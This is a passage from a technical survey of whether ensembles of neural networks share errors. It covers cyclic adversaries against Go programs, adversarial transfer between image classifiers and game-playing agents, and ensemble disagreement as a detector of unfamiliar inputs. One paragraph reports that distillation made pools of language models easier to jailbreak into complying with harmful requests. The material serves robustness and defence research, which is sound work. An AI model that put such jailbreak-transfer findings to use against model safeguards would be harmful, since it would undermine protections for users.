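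An ensemble that averaged KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would probably defeat the original adversary most of the time, if only because its moves would no longer match the adversary's predictions. Its averaged values could still be wrong. KataGo's influence could lead the ensemble to build a ring that Leela Zero would not have built by itself, and Leela Zero might then misjudge the ring too. The ensemble would probably do worse against an adaptive attack built with access to the whole ensemble. The retuned adversaries and Pelrine's wins suggest that such an attack could exploit a weakness the programs share.

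A direct measurement would record the values that other programs assign to lost positions from KataGo's games. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report such a comparison. Lan and colleagues (2022) studied altered positions instead of whole games. In Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, adding two carefully chosen moves to a position made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits, although the moves barely changed its estimated chance of winning at 800 visits. The summary covers only KataGo, so it does not show whether the same positions misled other programs. Wang and colleagues also object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

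The method is also limited for studying shared error because its reference is a deeper search by the same program. That is reasonable where 800 visits are enough to expose the mistake. But 800 visits are not enough for rings, so KataGo's false value would be treated as the true one in this kind of test.

### One adversary against ten checkpoints

The closest substitute for a test on an ensemble is an experiment with repeated rounds of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network, v₀, and the original adversary, a₀. They trained a new defender, v₁, on a mix of self-play and games against a₀, which made up about 18% of the total. They then trained a₁ to beat v₁, v₂ to resist a₁, and so on up to v₉ and a₉. Finally, they played every adversary against every defender and tabulated the win rates.

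In the table, each defender with at least 16 visits per move usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. The adversaries in turn usually beat the defenders from earlier rounds. The last adversary, a₉, could beat every defender from v₀ to v₉, even when they used a lot of search. Against v₉ it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training a₉ took 26% as much computing as training v₉.

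The attack used by a₉ carried over to most of the defenders it beat, even though a₉ had no recent practice against them. The records of each round had left the adversary's training data by the end of the next round, so remembering older opponents cannot fully explain this success.

An adversary that beats every defender separately may still fail to beat their average. Each game in the cross-table follows its own path because the adversary responds to that defender's moves, so the defenders may lose in different positions. Suppose that three networks each lose to the same adversary, but in three different rings. In the ring that defeats the first network, the three values for the lost position are +0.9, −0.8 and −0.8. Their mean is −0.23, which has the correct sign, and their disagreement is 0.80, a clear warning. If the second ring misleads only the second network in the same way, and the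 third ring only the third, the average is right about all three rings even though each network loses. If all three networks give the same ring +0.9, the average is also +0.9 and there is no warning.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on how similar the fatal rings are. Against v₉, a₉ tends to build a small, compact group inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues found the differences between the cyclic attacks subtle to human eyes. a₉ probably beats the other defenders with similar rings, which would mean that many of them misjudge similar positions. But each defender learned to resist one version of the attack and then lost to the next, so the same network may give very different values to two rings that look alike to a person.

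The defenders are also more alike than the members of most ensembles, since all nine rounds of defence together took 282 GPU-days, compared with about 21,700 for the network they started from. The December 2023 KataGo network is a better test of transfer. It shares KataGo's earlier training history, but it has a different convolutional architecture, and its defence came from Wu's hand-picked positions, not from games against these adversaries. Without any retuning, the last adversary won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. An adversary tuned on the December 2023 network won only 5% of games against v₉. Transfer between two networks can thus be much higher in one direction than in the other, but an error correlation is symmetric by definition, so a win rate cannot simply stand in for ρ.

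The cross-table also shows that a weak attack can make a defence look strong. Three of the adversaries, a₅, a₆ and a₈, did poorly against the defenders they had trained on, so v₅, v₆ and v₈ would have looked robust if the experiment had stopped there. Because a₉ also beat those three defenders, Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. Two more adversaries, trained on v₉ without access to the earlier defenders, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, where a₉ still won more than half.

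None of these experiments included an ensemble. A useful test would first play a₉ against the average of all ten networks and then retune it on that average, because the first step alone could produce misleading zeros like those in the earlier table. Retuning would take a lot of computing, since each position the defender evaluates would need ten network evaluations instead of one, and the attacks in these rounds already took 18 times as much computing as the defences.

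### Possible causes

Convolution was an obvious possible cause. Wu suggested that a convolutional network passes information about liberties around the ring without detecting when it has returned to a point already counted, so it would count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of a problem specific to rings. When they changed one or two stones to break a ring, without affecting which groups were alive or which move was best, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Within the network, the change was clearest in a few channels of one late layer, and training on ring positions altered the same channels.

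The transformer makes the same mistake, although it does not rely on passing information from neighbour to neighbour. On an 11 by 11 board, Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring position that is lost for White. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, or +0.60. After they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original ring correctly too. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error, but it may make the error somewhat worse, since the control network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another architecture would avoid the problem.

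Self-play is a more likely common cause. Rings are rare in normal games, and if neither copy of the program can attack one effectively, the training labels will contain the same mistake. In that case, more self-play would not help. In both the transformer and the control network, the vulnerability appeared early in training and did not fade as the programs improved.

Early KataGo versions played badly in the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening, until Wu added positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when they trained the transformer, and it lost one of its three professional games after misplaying that opening. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that separate self-play runs can leave the same gaps even when the architectures differ. Giving each ensemble member its own self-play games may therefore not be enough to make its errors independent.

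The weakness may also come from how neural networks generalise, regardless of where their training games come from. The defenders v₁ to v₉ trained on thousands of rings under attack, but each learned to defend against the version it trained on without learning the general rule that a person picks up from a few examples. More varied data might fix this, or the networks might still fail on the next variation. Every strong program in these tests learned through AlphaZero-style self-play, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of self-play from that of deep learning in general. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but they did not try it. Image classifiers learn from fixed labels without self-play, so they can be used to test whether separately trained networks share errors for other reasons.

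## Experiments on attacks that transfer between networks

Attacks on image classifiers are much older than the cyclic attack on Go programs. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) credit the same work with discovering transfer, which means that an image altered to fool one network often fools others that learned the same task. Liu and colleagues (2017) then attacked several networks at once by averaging their predicted probabilities and looking for an image that misled the average. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify this as the first ensemble attack. It was meant to fool a separate network that the attacker could not inspect, but the same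 calculation works against an ensemble that decides by averaging.

### Why two networks fall for the same change

The simplest attacks use the gradient of a network's loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the loss fastest. Whether the same change also misleads a second network depends on the angle between the two networks' gradients.

Linear models show this exactly, because their gradients are the same everywhere. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive the effect of an attack on one linear classifier on the loss of another. Suppose that a model's output is w · x and that a positive output predicts a win. For an input that really is a win, the change of length η that lowers model A's output fastest points directly against A's weight vector. It changes model B's output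 by:

−η · ‖w_B‖ · cos(angle between w_A and w_B)

The table applies this to three invented models and the input (1, 0.2), which all three classify correctly.

| Model | Weights | Angle to A | Output before | After attack on A (length 1) | After attack on A and C together (length 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0° | 0.76 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 16° | 0.92 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
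| C | (0.8, −0.6) | 90° | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.10 |

The attack on A also fools B, whose weights point in nearly the same direction, but it leaves C's output unchanged. A joint attack on A and C fools all three and needs to be only slightly longer. In general, if M members have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, a joint attack of length η lowers every output by η/√M. To lower every output by the same amount, an attacker therefore needs a change about 2.2 times as long for five members as for one. A joint attack is still possible when the transfer rate between members is zero, but it requires a larger change.

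With only two inputs, the change has to be about as large as the input itself. Images have far more inputs, so many tiny changes can add up. The networks that Huang and colleagues attacked take 28,224 numbers, from four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. If a linear model gives each number a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, changing every number by 0.001 in the harmful direction shifts the output by 0.28. Changing each number by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts it by 0.0017. Huang and colleagues note that deep networks are often close to linear over large regions, so the same reasoning applies to them, with the gradient in place of the weights.

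The angle does not capture every difference between two models, since they can have the same weights and differ only in where they place the boundary between classes. Hsu and colleagues expect that kind of diversity to give little protection. They also show that, for any two classifiers, the difference between their error rates on a set of attacked inputs is at most the share of those inputs on which they disagree. In experiments with small decision trees, they attacked the best tree and tested others of nearly equal accuracy on the same altered inputs. Trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on ordinary data tended to resist the attack better.

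Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why separately trained networks end up with similar gradients. According to the summary in Korkmaz's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), standard data sets contain features that help to predict the label but that an imperceptible change can alter. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not discourage networks from using these features. Two networks with different seeds can learn the same fragile features from the same data, and altering those features misleads both. A Go network might similarly learn to treat a large group with many liberties as safe, which is nearly always correct in self-play games but wrong for some rings.

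### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

A transfer rate does not show whether a whole pool of networks has one common weakness or several. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count the different attacks needed to break a chosen share of the pool. For a given image, an attack is an altered version within a permitted distance. Their measure for a pool of M networks is:

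(1/M) · the smallest number of altered images that together fool at least the chosen share

A network counts as broken if any one of the images fools it. The measure is 1/M if a single image is enough to break the chosen share of networks, and it is set to 1 if no set of images can do so.

Suppose there are two pools of twenty networks, and every attack fools exactly five networks in its pool. In the first pool, the networks form four groups of five and each group has its own weakness, so four attacks fool all twenty and the measure is 0.2. In the second pool, every attack fools the same four weak networks and one of the sixteen stronger ones, so fooling all twenty takes sixteen attacks and the measure is 0.8.

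Finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for one image that fools as many networks as possible, set those networks aside, and repeat the search on the rest. For image classifiers, they run each search from three random starting points, taking 40 gradient steps from each to increase the average loss of the remaining networks. The resulting count of attacks can be too high but never too low, so a weak search makes a pool look more varied than it is. By their theoretical bound, the procedure could need up to 3.8 times the minimum number of attacks for 17 of 20 networks, even if every search were perfect.

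They first applied the measure to three pools of 20 classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

| Pool | Networks | What differs between them | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | One hidden layer of 256 units | Starting weights only | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Same architecture | Also the sample of training data, random distortions of the images, and regularisation | 98.3% |
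| High diversity | 16 convolutional networks of several designs and 4 with one hidden layer | Also the architecture | 99.2% |

When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the high-diversity pool took substantially more attacks to defeat than the other two. It kept its advantage when the attacker could make larger changes. The low-diversity pool is close to a standard deep ensemble, except that its members also saw the training data in the same order.

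Part of the high-diversity pool's advantage may come from how robust its individual networks are. The measure also rises when individual networks are hard to fool, and this pool consists mostly of convolutional networks, which may resist small changes better. However, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that networks with similar individual robustness can form very different pools. Their second experiment supports this more directly, because it follows the same networks over time.

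In that experiment, a single "teacher" network with 99.5% accuracy labelled 240,000 further images of digits. The 20 networks in the high-diversity pool then continued training on these labels, a procedure known as distillation. On 1,000 test images, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual networks did not noticeably change.

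The experiment compares the pool before and after this training, so it does not separate the teacher's effect from that of the images. The networks had previously trained on different samples, then all trained on the same 240,000 images. Training a second pool on those images with human labels would show how much the teacher contributed.

Distillation had a similar effect on language models, where an attack is text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. In a pool of eight models, the average number of attacks needed to break all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on the output of one teacher, DeepSeek-R1. In a pool of six, it fell only slightly at first, from 3.3 to 3.1, then to 1.7 after further training on the output of a second teacher, Claude Opus. Individual language models also became easier to break. In a pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%,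 and the pool's measure at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%.

An ensemble of value networks trained on one program's self-play games resembles these students, because the program's blind spots affect the labels. The measure suits a set of separate programs better than an ensemble that averages its members' outputs. To fool the average, an opponent needs a single position that misleads enough members at once, so the useful figure is how many members one position can mislead, and by how much.

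### Transfer rates depend on the attack

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared more than a hundred published attacks under common settings. They changed each colour value in 1,000 photographs by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most of the attacks used only ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Wang, Ge and colleagues then tested the same altered images on other networks. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

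| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The same with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Many random transformations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

Transfer between a convolutional network and a transformer ranges from 7.5% to 90.6%, although every row uses the same two networks and the same limit on changes to the image. The first attack fits its changes too closely to ResNet-50. MEF searches for changes that still work when the image is slightly different, and OPS varies both the image and the network during its search. Such methods tend to find weaknesses that do not depend on ResNet-50's details.

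A low transfer rate can thus reflect a poor attack. Similarly, the original adversary's low win rates against other Go programs were weak evidence of how well a retuned one could do. Someone who tested only the first attack might conclude that a ResNet-50 and a ViT would make a safe pair.

Attacks also transfer better when they target several networks at once. When Wang, Ge and colleagues used Liu's averaging method with momentum on four convolutional networks, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin, two transformers that the attack did not use.

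These rates count every misclassification. A classifier with a thousand classes can be wrong in 999 ways, so two networks can both be wrong without agreeing. The benchmark also includes targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network outputs a particular wrong class. L2T, one of the strongest methods, fooled ViT on 63.2% of images when any wrong class counted, using 10 steps, and on 41.5% when the attack had to produce a chosen class, using 300 steps. Value networks have fewer ways to disagree when they are wrong, because every error on a lost position is an overestimate.

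### Agents that learn from their own experience

Classifiers in one experiment are usually trained on the same fixed data set. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, and its choices determine which situations it sees. Two agents with different random seeds therefore gather different training data, as two self-play programs do. Huang and colleagues thought this difference might prevent attacks from transferring.

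The experiments used agents trained on four Atari video games with three learning algorithms. Each combination was trained five times from different random weights, and up to three agents that scored within 80% of the best were kept. The attack slightly altered every screen image before the agent saw it, using gradients from either that agent or another one.

When the attacker had full access to an agent, changing its inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 often cut its score by half or more. Attacks were weaker when built on an agent trained with a different seed, and therefore on separate experience. Attacks built on an agent with a different algorithm were weaker still, but even those lowered the score significantly in most games.

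DQN learns a value function, which predicts the total future reward for each possible action. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) reports a test of two DQN networks with similar architectures, trained on the same stored experience. More than 70% of the perturbations built for the first network also affected the second. This setup resembles an ensemble of value networks trained on the same games, though a perturbation could count as affecting the second network without making it lose a game.

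Korkmaz tested whether perturbations transfer from one video game to another. In the main experiments, she computed a perturbation from a single random screen of one game and added it to every screen of a different game. The perturbation's impact is 0 if the agent keeps its normal score and 1 if it does as badly as an agent that always picks the worst action. Random noise of the same size had an impact between 0.03 and 0.08. The table compares perturbations computed with the elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner methods, and each result is an average over ten episodes.

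| Game under attack | From the same game, elastic-net | From another game, elastic-net | From another game, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Perturbations made with the elastic-net method transferred to all six games, but those made with the other method had no more impact than noise in three of the six. The elastic-net method differs mainly in concentrating its changes on fewer pixels, so the claim that agents share sensitive directions across games depends partly on the method used to find them.

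The score can also exaggerate how much an agent misjudges, because a modest but constant bias can ruin a whole game. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the action changes were to the same action, which left the agent stuck where almost any other action would have freed it.

Training agents to resist attacks did not remove the shared weakness. Korkmaz took perturbations from ordinary agents and applied them to agents trained with a leading defence. Perturbations from the same game had an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong, while those from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66. She attributes the transfer to fragile features that the games have in common. The agents also come from one family of network designs, which may make them sensitive to the same perturbations whatever the game.

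Later experiments extend parts of this work but do not repeat the tests of transfer between games. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study, also by Korkmaz, in which defended agents remained vulnerable to directions that did not depend on the particular agent. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, on one task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. Under perturbations built on one agent, the others scored on average about 55% to 77% below the maximum score, depending on the source agent. This gap includes any shortfall they had without an attack. Attacks on an agent's value prediction were one of the two types that transferred best. This suggests that ensembles of value functions may also be vulnerable to transferred attacks, though the evidence comes from a single task.

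### From pixels to board positions

An attacker can change thousands of inputs in an image by tiny amounts, but the smallest change to a Go position is a whole stone, so the 28,224 tiny changes in the linear example are not possible in Go. The position must also be legal, and the attacker must be able to reach it against a program that chooses half the moves.

One of Huang and colleagues' attacks, which changes a few pixels by large amounts, is a little closer to adding a stone in Go. In Pong, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. In most combinations of game and algorithm, this attack worked nearly as well on an agent with a different algorithm as on the agent it was built for. However, the fake ball changed only what the agent saw, while an extra stone changes the position itself and may change who is winning.

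That difference affects what transfer means. Image experiments assume that the correct label stays the same after a small change, so any change in the predicted class is an error. Suppose instead that the true value of a position x is w* · x, and that two networks each learn w* plus their own error vector. If each error vector is half as long as w*, and the three vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the networks' weights is 0.8. An experiment that treated the true value as fixed would find strong transfer. But moving a position along w* changes its true value, so both networks' outputs should change too. An opponent can gain only from the error vectors, and moving along the first network's error vector doesn't change the second network's output.

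Experiments that change the state itself avoid this problem. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares controllers trained by different algorithms for the same simulated robots. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, 98% of the adversarial states found for a controller trained with the PPO algorithm also worked on one trained with A2C, but only 13% worked in the opposite direction. An average over such pairs would hide that one member is much weaker than the other, a pattern that also appeared between Go programs.

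*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) describes a test in which each of five independently trained agents starts from 40 states altered to attack the other four. Even random alterations reduced the agents' rewards considerably, so a fair test has to compare transferred attacks with random ones. This design would suit board games well. A test of whether value networks misjudge the same lost positions needs a similar baseline, such as random lost positions from the same stage of the game.

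Attacks probably transfer because networks trained on common data learn the same predictive but unreliable features. This could happen in games too, and the ring in Go fits the description of such a feature. The percentages from image and video-game experiments do not apply to games such as Go, because they depend on perturbations that no player can make.

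## Experiments on whether members disagree about unfamiliar inputs

Networks that learn from the same data are often vulnerable to the same attacks. An ensemble could still give a useful warning if its members disagreed whenever an input was unlike their training data. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, usually with unfamiliar images from another dataset and no attacker.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that deep ensembles were more uncertain on off-distribution inputs. In their small regression example, combining several networks helped most far from the training points. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) later compared ensembles with other methods. According to the summary in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), ensembles were less overconfident than the alternatives on data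 that had shifted away from the training set. Both results concern an ensemble's total uncertainty, which can rise even when all the members give the same answer.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A classifier outputs a probability p for each class. The usual measure of its uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities:

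entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Disagreement here means mutual information, which measures how far the members' predictions are from the ensemble's on average. The table shows four invented ensembles, each with two members and two classes.

| Members' probabilities for the first class | Average entropy | Disagreement | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
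| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The last two ensembles are equally uncertain, one because both members are undecided and the other because its members are confident but contradict each other. Members can disagree strongly only when they are confident.

Abe and colleagues give a second version of the split, in which disagreement is a variance. It carries over to value networks. In a game without draws, a value v corresponds to a winning probability of (1 + v)/2, and their formula becomes:

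1 − v̄² = average of (1 − vᵢ²) + variance of the vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value from member i and v̄ is the mean. A value of 0 favors neither player. If every member gives an unfamiliar position a value between −0.1 and +0.1, their disagreement cannot exceed 0.1, however far the position is from their training data. A single value network also outputs 0 for familiar positions that are balanced, so an output near 0 doesn't reliably show that a position is unfamiliar either.

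### Disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the two parts separately in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks with different random seeds on photographs from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. They mixed test photographs from those classes with images from nine other sources that showed none of the 200 classes. A detector had to pick out the unfamiliar images using a single score, such as entropy or disagreement.

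Their main measure is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. By the usual convention, this is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to let through 95% of familiar ones. A random score would give 95%, and lower is better.

| Source of unfamiliar images | Entropy of a single network | Average entropy of the members | Entropy of the ensemble | Disagreement alone |
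|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classes, similar in content | 82.3 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 84.2 |
| Caltech-45 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 79.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 70.8 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.2 | 52.3 | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Mean over all nine sources | 62.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

Using five networks helped, but disagreement did worse than the entropy of one network on every source in the table. On iNaturalist it was barely better than chance at this threshold. Adding disagreement to the average entropy made detection worse on all four sources, by about one to five percentage points on three of them and by half a point on the fourth.

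The members still tended to disagree more about iNaturalist images than about familiar ones. If we draw one image of each kind at random, the iNaturalist image has higher disagreement 82% of the time and higher single-network entropy 90% of the time. (These probabilities are called AUROCs, and a random score gives 50%.) But the members disagreed even more about a small group of familiar images, and a threshold high enough to let most of those pass also lets nearly all the iNaturalist images pass.

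Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor result to the limit that average entropy places on disagreement. Each network tended to spread its probability over many classes on unfamiliar images, which made entropy a good detector but left the members little room to disagree. Among images with the same average entropy, the members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement was slightly higher on a collection of textures, which is also where the entropy of the whole ensemble was a better detector than the average entropy.

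The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement did best. Its creators selected these unfamiliar images because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that their own networks were also more confident on images selected this way, which allowed the networks to disagree more. They point to a similar finding in machine translation, where disagreement revealed when models confidently copied a foreign sentence instead of translating it.

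This exception matters for adversarial inputs because a value network's most dangerous errors are confident ones. KataGo's value for a lost ring is close to +1, so a second network's value could be much lower. However, each image in ImageNet-O had to fool only one network, so the result is encouraging for defense against attacks built on one member but does not extend to an adaptive attack on the ensemble.

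Xia and Bouganis attribute the five networks' better detection of unfamiliar images to averaging rather than to disagreement among the networks. They argue that each network's uncertainty is a detector with its own mistakes, and that averaging five detectors cancels some of them. They got their best results by averaging a different score, called energy, which they computed from each network's outputs before conversion to probabilities. Average energy had a false-positive rate of 40.1% on iNaturalist and 43.4% overall.

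### Unfamiliar or merely difficult

Abe and colleagues studied a milder kind of unfamiliarity, in which the classes stay the same but the images come from elsewhere. They trained ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and of three architectures on ImageNet. For unfamiliar data, they used newly collected versions of both test sets, photographs of the same ten classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

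Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images, as the usual argument predicts, but each member's predictions were also less certain on those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members' average uncertainty was equal, the difference in disagreement fell to almost nothing, about 1% in their two main examples. A few combinations of architecture and images showed larger increases, such as one architecture on images with heavy artificial noise, but there was no consistent pattern.

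For contrast, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, to 25 points on one side of a line. On the other side, its uncertainty about the curve was much higher at the same level of noise. The ensembles had no separate measure of distance from the data. Their disagreement rose on unfamiliar images to the extent that each member's own predictions were uncertain.

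Disagreement among an ensemble's members equals the improvement from averaging their predictions, by a version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network of about the same accuracy, and calculated how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore tends to be higher on images where a larger network would also do better than a single ResNet-18.

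A larger network will not correct errors that come from false self-play labels, and there is no reason to expect the smaller networks in an ensemble to disagree about them.

Across many image classifiers, accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The ensembles followed the same relationship as single networks, as did ensembles that combined different architectures of similar accuracy. Ensembles made fewer errors on unfamiliar images than their members did, but only by as much as their better accuracy on familiar images would predict.

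### When the rate of disagreement equals the error rate

Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained two networks separately on the same data and counted how often they chose different classes. The disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels, was close to the networks' error rate on test data. Kirsch and Gal (2022) examine why the two rates were close in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*.

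When 80% of separately trained networks classify a position as a win, two networks picked at random disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of such positions really are wins, a randomly picked network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The two rates match because the share of networks predicting a win equals the share of actual wins, a property called calibration. If all such positions are losses, the networks still disagree at a rate of 0.32, but their error rate is 0.8.

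The gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate is at most a suitably defined calibration error. But measuring that calibration error on a new kind of input requires labels for those inputs, and the method was supposed to work without them. Kirsch and Gal also report that ensembles are less well calibrated where their members disagree more, even on familiar data. A match between disagreement and error in ordinary self-play positions would therefore be weak evidence that disagreement tracks error in unusual ones.

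### Larger networks may disagree less

Program developers often move to larger value networks as they get more computing power. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that this can reduce disagreement. To show why, he first divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups and averaged the predictions within each group. With larger groups, the averages became more alike, and their disagreement became slightly worse at detecting photographs of house numbers. The networks themselves were unchanged, but averaging hid their differences within the groups. With infinitely large groups, the disagreement between groups would be zero.

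Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like such a group, because each layer combines the outputs of many units. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of their hidden layers. The unfamiliar inputs were images of clothing.

| Width of hidden layers | Extra disagreement on clothing | Detection by disagreement (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
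| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| ×2 | 0.194 | 0.835 |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The second column gives the average disagreement on clothing minus the average on digits. This difference fell by almost half from the narrowest networks to the widest, yet detection improved slightly. Disagreement fell on the digits too, so the clothing still stood out, and a detector that ranks images can use a lower threshold. But a lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the disagreement, so its actual size matters. With wider networks and the same multiple, the bound would subtract less on unfamiliar positions, even if the values there were no more accurate.

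Kirsch repeated an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who also found that disagreement shrank in larger networks. According to Kirsch, detection of unfamiliar inputs deteriorated significantly in their CIFAR-10 experiments, though not on the digits.

The explanation is less certain than the measurements. Kirsch extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide network by switching off different parts of it, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten full networks of the same width. This fits the idea that a wide network contains a hidden ensemble but, as he notes, does not prove it. He also says that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function from any starting weights. In the theory section's formula, however, each member keeps a term from its random initialization, so disagreement disappears in that limit only if the initial outputs are negligible.

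The effect of grouping also applies to search. If each member runs its own tree search and reports the average of 800 leaf values, much of the variation specific to single leaves averages out, so the averages will usually disagree less than the members do leaf by leaf.

### Networks that predict numbers

Unlike classifiers, value networks predict a number and learn from squared error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* by Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tests networks that are closer to value networks. These networks replace slow engineering simulations by predicting the air pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface from the car's shape. The researchers trained five networks with different random seeds on 3,252 cars with sloping "fastback" rears, and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars. Notchbacks resemble fastbacks more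 than estate cars do.

| Body style | Disagreement on pressure, relative to fastbacks | Pressure error, relative to fastbacks | Detection by disagreement (AUROC, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 1.007 | 1.037 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.64) |
| Estate | 1.108 | 1.346 | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.93) |

Disagreement hardly changed on notchbacks and could not reliably distinguish them from fastbacks, but this did little harm because the error hardly changed either. Disagreement detected estate cars well, and better than the two other methods in the comparison. However, it rose by only 11% while the error rose by 35%, so a multiple of the disagreement that just covered the typical pressure error on fastbacks would be about 18% too small for estates.

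The multiple has to be large even on fastbacks, where the errors were typically about three times the disagreement and the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations contained the correct value at only 68% of points. In the simple model of the theory section, a ratio of three implies an error correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. This estimate is crude because the model assumes errors of equal size everywhere, but it suggests that most of the error was common to all five networks.

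Rescaling helped a great deal. Tangsali and colleagues used another 100 fastbacks to fit a separate scaling factor, between 2.6 and 3.4, for each predicted quantity. The rescaled intervals contained 95.4% of the correct values on the test fastbacks and 94.7% on each of the other two body styles. These percentages cover every point and all four predicted quantities, so they can stay high even though the pressure error on estates grew more than the disagreement did. Within a single car, disagreement also tended to be higher where the error was larger, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. An ensemble can therefore give useful warnings even when its members share most of their error, if the shared error and the members' individual errors are large in the same places.

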